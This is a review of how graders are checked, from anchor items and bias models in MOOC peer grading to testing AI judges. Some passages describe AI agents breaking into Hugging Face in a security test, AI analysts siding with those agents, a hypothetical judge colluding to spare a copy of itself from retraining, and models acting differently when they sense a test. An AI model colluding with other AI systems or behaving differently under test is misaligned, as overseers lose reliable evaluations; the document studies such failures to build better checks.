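# Anchor items and rogue-rater detection, from MOOC peer grading to AI judges

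## How graders are checked, and why AI judges need checking

In peer grading, students grade one another's work and the course combines their grades into a score. Teachers have used it in ordinary classrooms for decades, partly because judging other people's work shows students what good work requires. Massive open online courses (MOOCs) made it necessary. These courses offer free university-level teaching to anyone online and may enrol tens or even hundreds of thousands of people. Software could mark the multiple-choice quizzes, but essays, designs and mathematical proofs needed a reader, and there were too many for any teaching staff to read.

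In peer grading, each student usually grades three to five submissions against a rubric, a list of criteria with the marks for each, and each submission receives the average or median of its grades. The graders are beginners in the subject and have their own work to finish. *Optimizing Peer Grading*, a review of 87 studies by Paul, Shah and colleagues (2025), describes students who grade too generously, others who grade too harshly and a few who grade arbitrarily. A course that relies on these grades needs a way to tell which graders to trust.

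### Anchors, consensus and spot checks

The most direct way to check graders is to use an anchor item, a piece of work that already has a trusted grade from staff or other experts. The course mixes it in with the ordinary work, the student grades it like everything else, and the course compares the two grades. Anchor items are also called "gold questions" or "sentinels". *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech, Do and colleagues, 2013) describes a Coursera design course that hid one among the five submissions each student graded. Anchors take staff time, though one staff grade can be used to check hundreds of students. They also take student effort. In one scheme that Paul, Shah and colleagues describe, the instructor had already graded half of the submissions assigned to each student, so half of the grading produced information only about the graders, not about ungraded work.

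A consensus check flags raters by comparing their grades with other raters' grades, without using trusted grades. This is circular, because a student's harshness can only be measured against the true quality of the work, which has to be estimated from grades that may themselves be harsh. Algorithms get round this by treating each submission's average grade as provisionally correct and estimating how far each grader tends to stray from it. They then correct the grades, recompute the averages and repeat until the results settle. This takes no staff time, but the only standard is the raters' own grades. In *Scaling Success*, Paul, Mantravadi and colleagues (2025) point out that the method assumes most graders are honest and competent, and that it can discount a minority that happens to be right.

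In a spot check, a trusted evaluator regrades a random share of the items after the raters have reported. An anchor has its trusted grade before the rater sees it, so the course can reuse it, but raters might learn to recognise it. A spot-checked item is ordinary work that nobody has singled out when the rater grades it, but the evaluator has to keep grading new items.

All these comparisons yield two quantities. Severity is how far a rater's scores sit, on average, below the trusted grades (a lenient rater has negative severity). Reliability is how little the scores scatter once severity has been removed. Suppose three essays have trusted grades of 60, 70 and 80. One student gives them 50, 60 and 70: a severity of ten points and no scatter whatever. Another gives 75, 55 and 80, which averages exactly 70, so the severity is zero, but two of the three grades are wrong by fifteen points. The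 first student's grades become perfectly usable once the course adds ten. Nothing of the kind will repair the second student's. Piech and colleagues express the same idea as a model in which

observed grade = true score + bias + random error.

Their bias is severity with the sign reversed, and their reliability is the inverse of the random error's variance. A consensus check only estimates the true score, so it measures severity relative to the other raters.

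### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of AI models or of people. The technical literature mostly calls this "LLM-as-a-judge", and sometimes an "autograder". The model receives the task, the answer and usually a rubric, and returns a score, a verdict such as pass or fail, or a preference between two answers. AI judges are attractive because they can save time and money. The research organisation RAND reports cases in which a simple AI judge needed less than a thousandth of both the time and the money that nonexpert human graders did.

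Developers and outside testers now use AI judges in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which they compare models. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of governments that work on measuring AI, describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as "increasingly central" to such comparisons. Safety testing also uses AI judges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models reports an "automated behavioral audit" for misaligned conduct among the tests before release. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of an earlier version of the audit, explains that one model plays out scenarios with the model under test, and a separate judge model scores the tested model's behaviour on some 30 dimensions.

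AI judges' scores are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to produce answers with higher rewards. Where no program can verify the answer, a judge's score can be the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a judge that gives one to five points on each of five criteria; the reward is five times the mean. If a judge overrates some kind of answer in a benchmark, the benchmark misreports the model. The same mistake does more damage in training because it makes the model produce more answers of that kind.

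Much of this falls under scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided, often with the help of other AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a standard formulation of each problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) wrote of making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) wrote of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the relevant skills. Anchor items seem well suited to the problem of quantity, because they need only a few expert grades to check a great many judgements. They are less suited to the problem of difficulty, because somebody still has to produce the trusted grade.

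An investigation in August 2026 shows why AI judges need checking. Agents built by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test, and the nonprofit evaluator METR sent three people to investigate. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, which Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, likens to 10,000 novels. METR (2026) writes that the scale forced it to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". Some of these sided with the agents they were reviewing. Albergotti reports that one AI analyst did not clearly mark an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, partly because the attacker had approval "from the board", meaning the message board where the agents had been plotting.

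### Three ways for a rater to go wrong

A rogue rater is any human or AI rater whose scores should not be trusted, whatever the cause. The cause matters for detection because evidence that exposes one kind of rogue rater can make another look reliable.

In the ordinary case, a rater examines the work but grades it wrongly, through bias or inaccuracy. For example, a student might take ten points off every essay because the rubric seemed to demand perfection, or an AI judge might give the longer of two equally good answers a higher score. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, list this preference for length among the known biases of AI judges, along with leniency and sensitivity to the order of the answers. METR's charitable analysts are another example. The natural way to detect these errors is to compare the rater's grades with trusted ones, using enough of them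 to distinguish a steady bias from chance.

A lazy rater, whatever the motive, scores work without examining what the score should depend on. For example, a student might give five projects full marks without opening them. An AI judge asked whether a report's sources support its claims might pass the report without consulting any source, because the prose is fluent and the citations are correctly formatted. Comparing a rater's scores with trusted grades can be badly misleading here. If most of the projects deserve high marks, the student's scores will be close to the staff's, and the student will look like a reliable, slightly lenient grader. An anchor with a serious flaw that only a reader would notice is a better test, and so is a record of what the rater opened and for how long.

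Collusion means that raters depart from honest scores to benefit one another or a shared aim. For example, two friends might agree to give each other top marks and grade everybody else fairly. Both would do well on anchors supplied by the staff, since neither has a reason to cheat on those, so the staff would need to check how the two graded each other. An AI judge would be colluding if it passed faulty work by another copy of the same model because a bad score might lead the developers to retrain that copy. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) ask whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company, but leave the question for later work. Agreement between judges is weak evidence of collusion by itself, because judges that learned from much the same text can make similar errors, such as overrating long answers, without favouring each other.

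### Two meanings of "calibration"

Writers on grading use "calibration" for two different procedures. The first trains or screens raters before they start grading. Students in the Coursera course had to assess a practice submission correctly before they could grade their classmates. Another course in Paul, Shah and colleagues' review kept peer review locked until a team of reviewers reached 60% agreement with the instructor's scores. Developers do the equivalent when they compare an AI judge's assessments with those of experts and rewrite its rubric or instructions until the two agree well enough.

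The second procedure leaves the rater alone and corrects the scores afterwards. If a student grades ten points too severely, the course adds ten points to the grades that student gives. It can also give an unreliable grader less weight in the average. NAAIMES mentions a statistical version for AI judges, called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People regrade a random 300 of them and pass 74%, while the judge had passed 82% of the same 300. The judge was eight points too generous on the sample, so the estimated pass rate for the whole set is corrected to 72%. This correction can't be used to tell which of the other 9,700 verdicts were wrong.

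An entrance test can't detect a rater who qualifies and later stops reading the work. Correction can use evidence from the whole period of grading, but it only works on errors that are regular enough to estimate. If a student grades work without opening it, the grades contain no judgment of the work for correction to recover.

### What the checks take for granted

Five assumptions stand behind these checks. Not every check needs all of them.

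1. The trusted grade is right. If it is wrong, the check penalises whoever graded accurately. Staff can misjudge work, and a vague rubric can support two defensible grades. Piech and colleagues suspected the rubric when staff and the mass of students disagreed, and for their own analysis they took the students' average as the truth. For AI judges the trusted grade usually comes from people, which becomes a problem where the work is beyond the people available.

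2. The rater cannot tell an anchor from ordinary work. A student who recognises the staff's item can grade it with care and rush the rest. The students on Coursera did not know that one of their submissions was an anchor. With AI judges, concealment may be harder to confirm. NAAIMES warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and that a model's failure to mention the test does not show that it went unnoticed.

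3. The anchors resemble the work that matters. Staff may prefer clear examples, because those are easy to grade with confidence, and a rater's success on clear examples is poor evidence about muddled ones. NAAIMES accordingly asks for comparison with human judgements on a representative sample. Dev and colleagues add that agreement with people on a small set gives little assurance once the format, wording or length of the answers changes.

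4. The rater behaves the same way from item to item and over time. Any inference from ten anchors to a thousand other items depends on this. Students get tired, or better at grading. An AI judge can give different scores to the same answer on two runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and the company that serves the model may change its configuration without notice. The surroundings of a question matter as well: Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, give the example of a judge that found a reply in breach of a rule when it checked that rule alone, and found no breach when the rule was part of a long list.

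5. Raters err independently of one another. An anchor check on a single rater can do without this, but a consensus check cannot. If one student is too harsh and another too lenient, averaging brings the grade closer to the truth and the odd one out is probably wrong. If most raters share a mistake, averaging preserves it and the odd one out may be the only one who is right. The effective number of votes expresses the loss: it is the number of independent raters that would carry as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated. Five judges that always make the same mistakes amount to one vote, and AI judges do share many of their errors.

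## Hidden staff-graded work in Coursera's design course

### Calibrated Peer Review

Teachers were testing student graders on staff-graded work well before MOOCs existed. In the 1990s, the University of California, Los Angeles created Calibrated Peer Review, a web program for teaching scientific writing in large classes. Each student hands in an essay and grades three classmates' essays by answering set questions, such as whether the essay has a descriptive topic sentence, according to the university's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2018). Students must first grade three calibration essays that the instructor has already scored. These include a model answer and common student errors, according to Russell (2008), in *Calibrated Peer Review*. Students can grade their classmates only if their calibration scores fall within limits that the instructor sets.

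The program also uses the calibration essays to decide how much each student's later grades count. It compares the student's scores with the instructor's and assigns a Reviewer Competency Index from 1 to 6, which weights the grades the student gives to classmates (Wise, 2004, *Better Understanding Through Writing*). The program thus calibrates in both senses of the word. Its weakness is that students know which essays are the test, so the index measures how well they grade when they know they are being checked, yet the program applies it to essays that have no staff score.

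Without such training, students may read uncritically, giving good scores and few suggestions. Song, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Better Training in Peer Assessment*, had this worry when they piloted calibration in another system, Expertiza. In the largest of the early studies, *Improvement in Writing and Reviewing Skills with Calibrated Peer Review*, Gunersel and Simpson (2009) followed 789 students of nine instructors and found that both writing and reviewing improved with repeated use. The gap between strong and weak students also narrowed, though some narrowing would occur anyway because the study sorted students by their first scores, which are partly luck. Russell, Van Horne and colleagues (2017), in *Variability in students' evaluating processes in peer assessment with calibrated peer review*, found that 132 students agreed with an expert overall, but their grades for middling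 and poor writing varied, whatever their ability as reviewers.

The training also takes time. Students are tested again at the start of every assignment, and *Mechanical TA*, which describes an alternative system, mentions a study in which students complained about this. *A Tool to Facilitate Calibrated Peer Reviews in Software Engineering Education* reports that test scores were better but that running the reviews took instructors more work than it saved them in grading.

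### The training gate and the hidden anchor

In *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes*, Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues (2013) adapted the procedure for a free Coursera version of Stanford's introductory course on human-computer interaction (designing software and devices around their users). The course ran twice in 2012, and students designed a website over five assignments. Right after each deadline, staff graded about a dozen submissions, using eight for training and keeping the rest to measure accuracy.

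Before grading classmates, a student had to grade a training submission. The program then showed the staff's grade with an explanation. The student repeated this with other training submissions until the two grades were close or the student had made five attempts, and then moved on to classmates' work. This training gave weak graders more practice but didn't keep them out, so the course still needed a way to check their later grading.

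It did this with the hidden anchors, one of which was among the five submissions each student graded. Piech and colleagues, who analysed the same course, report three to five anchors per assignment, while Kulkarni and colleagues report four to ten. Since every student had to grade at least one, each anchor collected about 160 student grades. The anchors took up a fifth of the students' grading effort, so an ordinary submission received four grades instead of five.

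Kulkarni and colleagues first used the anchors to measure the system as a whole. The course gave each submission the median of its peer grades, so they drew five of an anchor's student grades at random and compared their median with the staff grade, repeating this 1,000 times for each anchor. In the first run of the course, 56.9% of the medians fell within 10 percentage points of the staff grade. Piech and colleagues quote the other 43% as the share of submissions graded more than 10 points off, with some as much as 70 points off. In the second run, after the staff had rewritten the rubrics, 65.5% of the medians fell within 10 points.

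Part of this gap comes from disagreement among the staff. When the course ran a third time, three staff members graded each of 50 submissions and disagreed by an average of 6.7 points, while students disagreed with one another by an average of 25. All three staff members were within 10 points of the assignment's grade on only 42% of the submissions.

If the students' errors were independent, adding graders would cancel most of them out. Kulkarni and colleagues could test this because each anchor had so many grades. Going from five graders to eleven raised the share of medians within 10 points of the staff grade from about 60% to 64%. Using 101 graders, more than any course could assign to each submission, would have raised it only to about 68%. Random errors by individual students can explain hardly any of the disagreement that remains with that many graders, so the students as a group were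 grading differently from the staff.

Kulkarni and colleagues also used the anchors to give graders feedback. In an experiment with 756 students, some saw a message above the grading form showing whether their grade on the previous assignment's anchor had been too high, too low or about right. The median grades from this group differed from the staff grades by 6.77 points, compared with 7.74 for students who saw no message. The gain was small, but the method needed only one anchor per student and no statistical modeling.

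### Estimating the bias of each grader

Piech and colleagues wanted to correct the grades after students had given them. They had data from both 2012 runs, covering 7,240 students, 13,972 submissions and 63,199 peer grades. Their basic model, PG1, makes four assumptions.

1. Each submission has a true score, *s*, which nobody observes. The true scores in an assignment follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) around some average.
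2. Each grader has a bias, *b*, in percentage points. Biases follow a normal distribution around zero, so the model takes the average grader to be neither lenient nor severe.
3. Each grader has a reliability, *τ*, also called precision. Reliabilities follow a gamma distribution, a standard choice for quantities that must be positive.
4. The grade that a grader gives to a submission is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean *s + b* and variance 1/*τ*.

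For example, suppose a submission has a true score of 70, and a grader has a bias of +8 and random error with a standard deviation of 8 points, which is a precision of 1/64. This grader's grades would centre on 78, and about two thirds would fall between 70 and 86.

Only the grades are known, and the true scores, biases and reliabilities depend on one another. Piech and colleagues mostly used Gibbs sampling to estimate them, which starts with a guess for every quantity. It then draws a new value for each true score from the range that is plausible given the current biases and reliabilities, does the same for each bias and reliability, and repeats. They ran 800 rounds, discarded the first 80 and averaged the rest. The spread of the draws for a submission shows how uncertain its score is.

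They also tried expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates in a similar way but computes a best estimate at each step instead of making a random draw, as Gibbs sampling does. EM took seven seconds and Gibbs sampling about five minutes, and their accuracy was almost identical. Gibbs sampling shows the uncertainty more naturally.

Two extensions use further information about the graders. PG2 lets each grader's bias on one assignment start from the same grader's bias on the last, so that evidence can accumulate over the course. PG3 goes back to a single assignment and ties a grader's reliability to the grade that the grader's own submission deserves:

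precision = *θ*₁ × grader's own true score + *θ*₀.

The two *θ* values are the same for all students, so the computer estimates only two numbers, whereas PG1 needs a separate reliability for each student. The idea fits the data fairly well. Students with higher scores were generally more reliable graders, although the very best were slightly less accurate than those just below them. As a side effect, the way students grade can influence their own marks.

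Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference*, count four later models in this series, up to PG7, and add two features of their own. One is a variable for whether the grader made any effort, and the other accounts for rounding. Two graders who both put a design at about 3.5 out of 5 may report a 3 and a 4, and a model that treats those reports as exact will infer a disagreement that doesn't exist.

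### How much the correction gained

To test the models, Piech and colleagues removed all of one anchor's grades and estimated the graders' biases and reliabilities from the remaining data. Then, 3,000 times per anchor, they drew four of its student grades at random, computed a score from them and compared it with the "true" score. They chose their models using only the first run of the course and kept the second for a final test. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses more weight than small ones.

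| Method | Error, first run | Error, second run | Within 10 points, first run | Within 10 points, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of four grades | 7.95 | 6.43 | 81% | 88% |
| Bias only | 5.42 | 4.84 | 92% | 96% |
| PG1: bias and reliability | 5.40 | 4.81 | 94% | 96% |
| PG2: bias carried over | 5.40 | 4.75 | 94% | 97% |
| PG3: reliability tied to own score | 5.30 | 4.73 | 95% | 97% |

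The best model cut the error by a third in the first run and by about a quarter in the second. (Piech and colleagues give 31% for the second, but a fall from 6.43 to 4.73 is 26%.) Nearly all of this improvement, 95% according to Piech and colleagues, came with the simplest model, which estimates a bias for each grader and treats all graders as equally reliable.

Correcting for bias may explain less of the improvement than this suggests. Unlike the median, the simple model also uses the distribution of scores in the class to pull extreme results towards the average. With only four noisy grades per submission, this alone would reduce the error, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

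Estimating graders' reliability added very little. To find out why, Piech and colleagues generated artificial grades that followed PG1 exactly. Even with these grades, the model could not estimate reliability well when each student had graded four or five submissions. Estimating reliability began to help noticeably once each student had graded more than ten.

A fifth peer grade per submission would have reduced the error more than any of the refinements did, to 4.19 in the first run and 4.36 in the second. Each submission got only four peer grades because every student also had to grade an anchor.

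### Three anchors and an eight-point bias

A worked example shows how little a few anchors reveal about one person. Suppose a grader has marked three anchors 8, 7 and 9 points above their trusted grades. The average difference is 8 points, and it is tempting to take 8 points off everything this grader marks. But suppose that biases in the class have a standard deviation of 5 points around zero, and that the random error in a single grade has a standard deviation of 8. A bias of 8 would then be unusual, while three lucky or unlucky grades in the same direction would not. The best estimate weighs the two against each other:

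estimated bias = average difference × (*n* × 5²) / (*n* × 5² + 8²)

where *n* is the number of anchors. For three anchors the fraction is 75/139, or 0.54, and the estimated bias is 4.3 points. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The estimate is still very uncertain: the 95% range runs from about −2 to 11, so the course can't even be confident that the grader is lenient.

This grader may have less random error than the rest, since 8, 7 and 9 are so close together. But a grader with the ordinary 8 points of random error will produce three differences at least this close together about 1.5% of the time. In a class of 3,600, that makes more than fifty ordinary graders who look this consistent. This is also why reliability is much harder to estimate than bias.

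If the average difference stayed at 8 points, the estimated bias would be 2.2 points after one anchor, 6.4 after ten and 7.6 after fifty. Students in the Stanford course submitted about two assignments on average, so a typical student graded two anchors. Two anchors are enough for a small correction or a message about grading too high, but far too few to label anyone a rogue rater.

Ordinary submissions can supply more evidence about the same grader's bias, and they are nearly as good as anchors for measuring it. Suppose the course compares the grader's score with the average score from three classmates who graded the same submission. With the figures used above, random error and the classmates' own biases give this comparison a variance of about 94, while a comparison with an exact trusted grade would have a variance of 64. One anchor is therefore worth about one and a half ordinary submissions,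 but only if the classmates err independently.

### Graders who change

Collecting anchors over several assignments would give a better estimate if graders' bias and reliability stayed the same. Piech and colleagues found that a grader's estimated biases on consecutive assignments correlated at 0.33. The correlation for reliability was low, and they did not try to carry reliability estimates from one assignment to the next.

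The 0.33 correlation for bias probably understates how stable the graders were, because noise in the two estimates weakens it. If each estimate were based on four grades with the spreads used in the worked example, the true correlation would be about 0.54. Even then, last week's bias would account for less than a third of the variation in this week's. PG2 was designed to use this correlation, and it improved on PG1 by 0.06 points in the second run and not at all in the first.

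Some of the change may be good. Kulkarni and colleagues found that agreement with the staff generally rose during the course, and their message about bias was meant to change how people graded. A course that tells a lenient grader to be stricter and also subtracts last week's leniency from this week's grades will correct for the same leniency twice.

A student's bias also depends on the quality of the submission. Piech and colleagues noticed that students graded towards the middle, scoring poor submissions too high and excellent ones too low. A student whose only anchor is poor will therefore tend to look lenient, and one whose only anchor is excellent will tend to look severe, even if the two grade identically. PG1 has a single bias per grader, so it can't represent this. A course could reduce the problem by giving each student anchors of different quality, or by comparing each student with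 others who graded the same anchor.

### What counted as the truth

Although staff had graded the anchors, Piech and colleagues, who suspected the rubric was flawed, tested their models against the students' average grade. They didn't use the staff's grades to train the models either. The improvement from 7.95 to 5.30 therefore shows that a corrected score from four students comes closer to the consensus of 160 students, but not that it comes closer to the grade staff would have given.

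In the second run, the median of four student grades was within 10 points of the student consensus 88% of the time. When Kulkarni and colleagues compared the median of five student grades with the staff grade in the same run, the figure was 65.5%. The two calculations differ in some details, but most of the gap must come from comparing with the staff grade instead of the student consensus.

Ambiguous rubrics explain some of the gap. Kulkarni and colleagues found that staff disagreed among themselves on almost exactly the same questions as students did, and that clearer wording helped. But the same gap would appear if the students had all missed something that the staff saw. If every student in a class marked 10 points too high, PG1 would still estimate an average bias of zero. Piech and colleagues suggest, but did not test, feeding staff grades into the estimation so that the model gives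 more weight to students who grade like the instructors.

### Hard submissions

In a course at the University of Hamburg, teaching assistants graded every submission and students graded the same ones. Each student graded about 57 submissions over the semester, which gave plenty of evidence about each grader. *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg, 2015) tested several methods on these grades. One was the simplest form of anchor correction, which averages the differences between a student's grades and the assistants' on some submissions, then subtracts that average from the student's grades on others. The paper also tested models like PG1, with and without the assistants' grades. On artificial data, such models did very well and could match the accuracy of a plain average of nine grades with only four. On the real grades, no method improved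 on the plain average.

They found the reason by looking at submissions to which an assistant had given no marks and the students had given many. Typically the solution was wrong and most of the students had missed the error. These students didn't understand that particular proof, but they weren't generally lenient, so a correction based on their other grades can't help.

de Alfaro and Shavlovsky (2023), in *Dynamics of Peer Grading*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They analysed 113,169 reviews of 25,633 submissions from CrowdGrader, a peer-grading tool used mostly in universities and high schools. On average, students were the main source of error. In a model that allowed for both imprecise students and hard submissions, the students accounted for over two thirds of it.

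The pattern was different for large errors. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky measured how much knowing that one review was more than 20 points off helps predict whether another was, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction). The figure was 0.082 for two reviews of the same submission and 0.017 for two reviews by the same student. Both are low, but large errors were about five times more closely tied to the submission than to the student.

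This result also depends on which grades the errors are measured against. It comes from the 7,675 reviews in 19 assignments, mostly in computer science, for which instructors had graded at least 30% of the submissions. When de Alfaro and Shavlovsky instead measured errors against the average of the students' own grades, leaving out the highest and lowest, the two figures were almost equal, at 0.020 and 0.019. Comparing students' grades with their own average doesn't reveal errors that most of them share.

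Piech and colleagues' method had virtually no benefit on CrowdGrader, which de Alfaro and Shavlovsky attribute to these hard submissions. The graders may also have been more alike than those in a MOOC, and by default the tool based 15% of a student's mark on accurate grading. But Bradley found in *Addressing Bias to Improve Reliability in Peer Review of Programming Coursework* that a related model made real assessments at Durham University more reliable. Correcting for bias seems to help when graders differ from one another consistently, so a course has to check whether its own graders do.

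De Alfaro and Shavlovsky recommend other remedies for hard submissions, such as having an instructor grade those on which students disagree, although this will miss any that students agree on but grade wrongly. CrowdGrader also gave each submission an anonymous forum, where a grader who could not get a program to run could ask its author for help.

A grader who is 30 points off on an anchor may be careless, or the anchor may be one that nearly everyone misgrades. The Stanford design can help distinguish these cases because about 160 other students graded the same anchor. If most of them were also about 30 points off, the error is weak evidence that this particular grader was careless.

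## Graders who give full marks without looking

Students in Rice University's introductory Python course on Coursera wrote small games, and each student graded five classmates' programs as well as their own. Graders had to play each game to find out whether it worked, so doing this properly took about ten minutes per program, or an hour per assignment. Students who didn't grade received a 20% penalty. *Grading the Graders* (Lu, Warren et al., 2015) reports that a common response was to give everyone a perfect score. One student gave a stopwatch program 8 points out of 13 and explained each deduction, while another gave the same program all 13 and wrote only "Very fancy timer :) Great job."

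To measure the problem, Lu and colleagues wrote software that ran each program through many sequences of simulated events and checked its responses. They tested two assignments, the stopwatch and a card-matching game called Memory. Where the software found an error that should have cost at least one point, graders still gave full credit 53% of the time (4,168 of 7,855 grades). Where it found no error, they took off more than one point only 2% of the time (292 of 16,427). Nearly all the mistakes were therefore too generous, as one would expect from graders who hadn't run the programs and so had no faults to report.

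Adding more graders doesn't solve this. If each grader independently has a 53% chance of giving full marks to a faulty program, the median of five grades will be full marks 56% of the time. A consensus check would do harm, because it would tend to flag the students who had found the fault.

### Whether monitoring makes graders look

Lu and colleagues considered using anchors but decided against it. Many of their students enjoyed discussing classmates' work in the course forums, and the researchers expected the anchors to become a popular topic there. They also thought it counter-productive to punish people who had joined a free course simply to learn. They chose instead to test whether students would grade better if other students graded their grading.

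The experiment took place in the autumn 2013 session, which 120,000 students joined and 7,500 finished. The 3,015 volunteers were split at random:

- 2,412 students rated other students' grading and had their own grading rated.
- 301 students only had their own grading rated.
- 302 students graded as usual.

A few days after each round of peer grading, students in the large group received five random submissions. For each rubric item, they saw the scores and comments of six graders and rated each as good, neutral or bad. Later, they and the students in the monitored-only group could see how others had rated their grading. The ratings carried no reward or punishment.

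Monitoring alone had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues compared the monitored-only group with the control group on six measures in each of two assignments, and only one of the twelve differences was statistically significant. That difference was 0.03 points out of 13, on programs that worked.

Students in the large group, who also rated others' grading, graded better. Lu and colleagues counted a "bad job" as a grade that disagreed with the software about whether a program deserved full marks, or a review with no comments at all. On the second assignment, 35% of the large group's grading met this definition, compared with 41% for the other two groups combined. The effect lasted through the three assignments after the experiment, when the large group's median comment was about 30% longer than the other groups', although it had been no longer before the experiment.

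This is weaker evidence of careful grading than it may seem, because Lu and colleagues measured only comment length after the experiment. The large group wrote more but hardly took off more points. During the experiment, they gave faulty stopwatch programs an average of 12.02 points out of 13, compared with 12.07 from the others. Some of the improvement also appeared on the first assignment, before anyone had seen a classmate's grading. Lu and colleagues attribute this early improvement to enthusiasm about being in the full version of the study. More of the large group also dropped out. By the second assignment, 58% still met the study's requirements, compared with 64% of the monitored-only group.

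Lu and colleagues suspect that anchors would not motivate students either. They may be right, at least when nothing depends on how students do on the anchors. But a course can also use anchors to identify whose grades to discount, which works even if students don't change how they grade.

### What full marks on a flawed anchor reveal

The 53% figure doesn't mean that 53% of graders were lazy, since some students will have run the program and missed the fault. Suppose that careful graders miss 20% of faults and lazy graders miss all of them. If *L* is the share of lazy graders, then

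*L* + 0.2 × (1 − *L*) = 0.53,

which gives *L* = 0.33/0.8, or about 41%.

Now suppose the course gives a student an anchor with a known fault, and the student awards full marks. Out of 100 students, all 41 lazy ones would do this, and so would about 12 of the 59 careful ones. The probability that this student is lazy is therefore 41/53, or 78%. After *n* flawed anchors, all with full marks, the probability is

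0.41 / (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.2ⁿ).

The answer depends on the assumption that careful graders miss 20% of faults, so the table also shows the results for 40%. At 40%, fewer lazy graders are needed to explain the Rice figure.

| Flawed anchors given full marks | Probability of laziness if careful graders miss 20% | If careful graders miss 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 41% | 22% |
| One | 78% | 41% |
| Two | 95% | 63% |
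| Three | 99% | 81% |

So three flawed anchors can give strong evidence that a grader is lazy, whereas three ordinary anchors gave only a vague estimate of a grader's bias. But in a class of 10,000 with the 20% miss rate, about 47 careful students would miss all three faults.

A flawless anchor is almost useless for identifying lazy students, who give everything full marks. If careful students always gave it the full marks it deserves, the probability of laziness would stay at 41% however many such anchors the course used. In practice, careful students sometimes take points off sound work. At Rice, 2% of grades on sound work included such a deduction. Even if careful students made all of these deductions, full marks on ten flawless anchors in a row would raise the probability of laziness to only 49%.

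Correcting for leniency doesn't help either. Suppose three stopwatch anchors deserve 13, 13 and 12 points, and a lazy student gives each of them 13. The correction would take a third of a point off each of the student's grades, so the student's 13 for a program that doesn't run would only drop to 12⅔.

The best fault to plant in an anchor is one that graders will easily notice if they run the program but can't detect otherwise, such as a button that does nothing. If careful graders missed the fault only 5% of the time, full marks on a single anchor would raise the probability that a grader is lazy from 41% to 93%.

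The calculation also treats each student as always lazy or always careful. The Rice figures are shares of grades, not of students, so the same 53% could come from students who run some programs and give the rest full marks without running them. Such students will catch the faults in some anchors and miss others, so one caught fault doesn't prove that a student examines everything.

A blank submission is an extreme kind of flawed anchor. Class Central's *The Problems of Peer Assessments at Scale* describes a learner on a course about academic note-taking who had to grade several blank submissions from other learners. People apparently submit them because some graders don't look, so even a blank page may pass. A blank anchor would expose a grader who never opens submissions, but not one who only glances at them.

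### What laziness means for an AI judge

An AI judge's score may not depend on the quality it is supposed to assess, even though the judge doesn't get tired or gain free time by finishing early. It may give credit to an empty answer or pass code without running it. Evaluators can test for this by changing only that quality and checking whether the score changes. A flawed anchor provides this test if the judge also grades a sound version of the same work.

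If the score doesn't change, the judge may never have received the evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) give the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant found three relevant passages but answered that they did not contain enough information. An AI judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

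Kumar and colleagues tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On a dataset of claims to check against sources, the judges' accuracy ranged from 57% to 59% without the source and from 78% to 80% with it, where 50% is chance. On another dataset, the strongest judge scored 0.217 without the source and a mid-priced judge scored 0.336 with it. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its complaints that are correct. A flawed anchor would expose all the judges without the source, but the remedy is to give them the source, and telling them to be more careful would achieve little.

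*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a judge may have to run a code patch or reread the files an AI agent has changed to tell whether the agent succeeded. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares two ways of checking 120 computer tasks that AI agents had attempted. An AI judge that read the agent's actions and looked at screenshots agreed with human verdicts on 95 tasks, while a program that inspected the state of the software agreed on 113. The judge could ask for more screenshots, but some failed tasks look roughly right on screen. An anchor for such a judge should therefore look finished but contain a fault that only inspecting the result would reveal.

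### Empty and irrelevant answers

Null-input tests are the AI equivalent of the blank submission. The tester gives the judge an answer with no relevant content, or two identical answers, and checks whether it gives credit anyway.

Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, included such tests in a benchmark of 81 German public-law exam cases. Three AI judges compared each essay with a reference solution, and the benchmark used the median of their scores. When the researchers submitted the reference solution as the essay, it scored 100 on every case. The solution to a different case scored 0 despite being expert legal writing, as did an answer that only repeated the facts of the case. Zubaer and colleagues call these the easy cases, since a judge that has the reference can recognise an essay about something else without any legal judgement. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*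 (2026) also found that an AI scoring system penalised off-topic answers heavily and often gave them the lowest possible score.

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of identical answers, which should be judged ties. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, declared a tie in all 40 pairs that contained ordinary text but picked a winner in all 80 pairs where both answers were empty or contained only spaces. The pooled error rate would be 67%, even though every error came from blank input. The empty and spaces-only tests each repeated a single prompt, so the 80 failures amount to about two observations.

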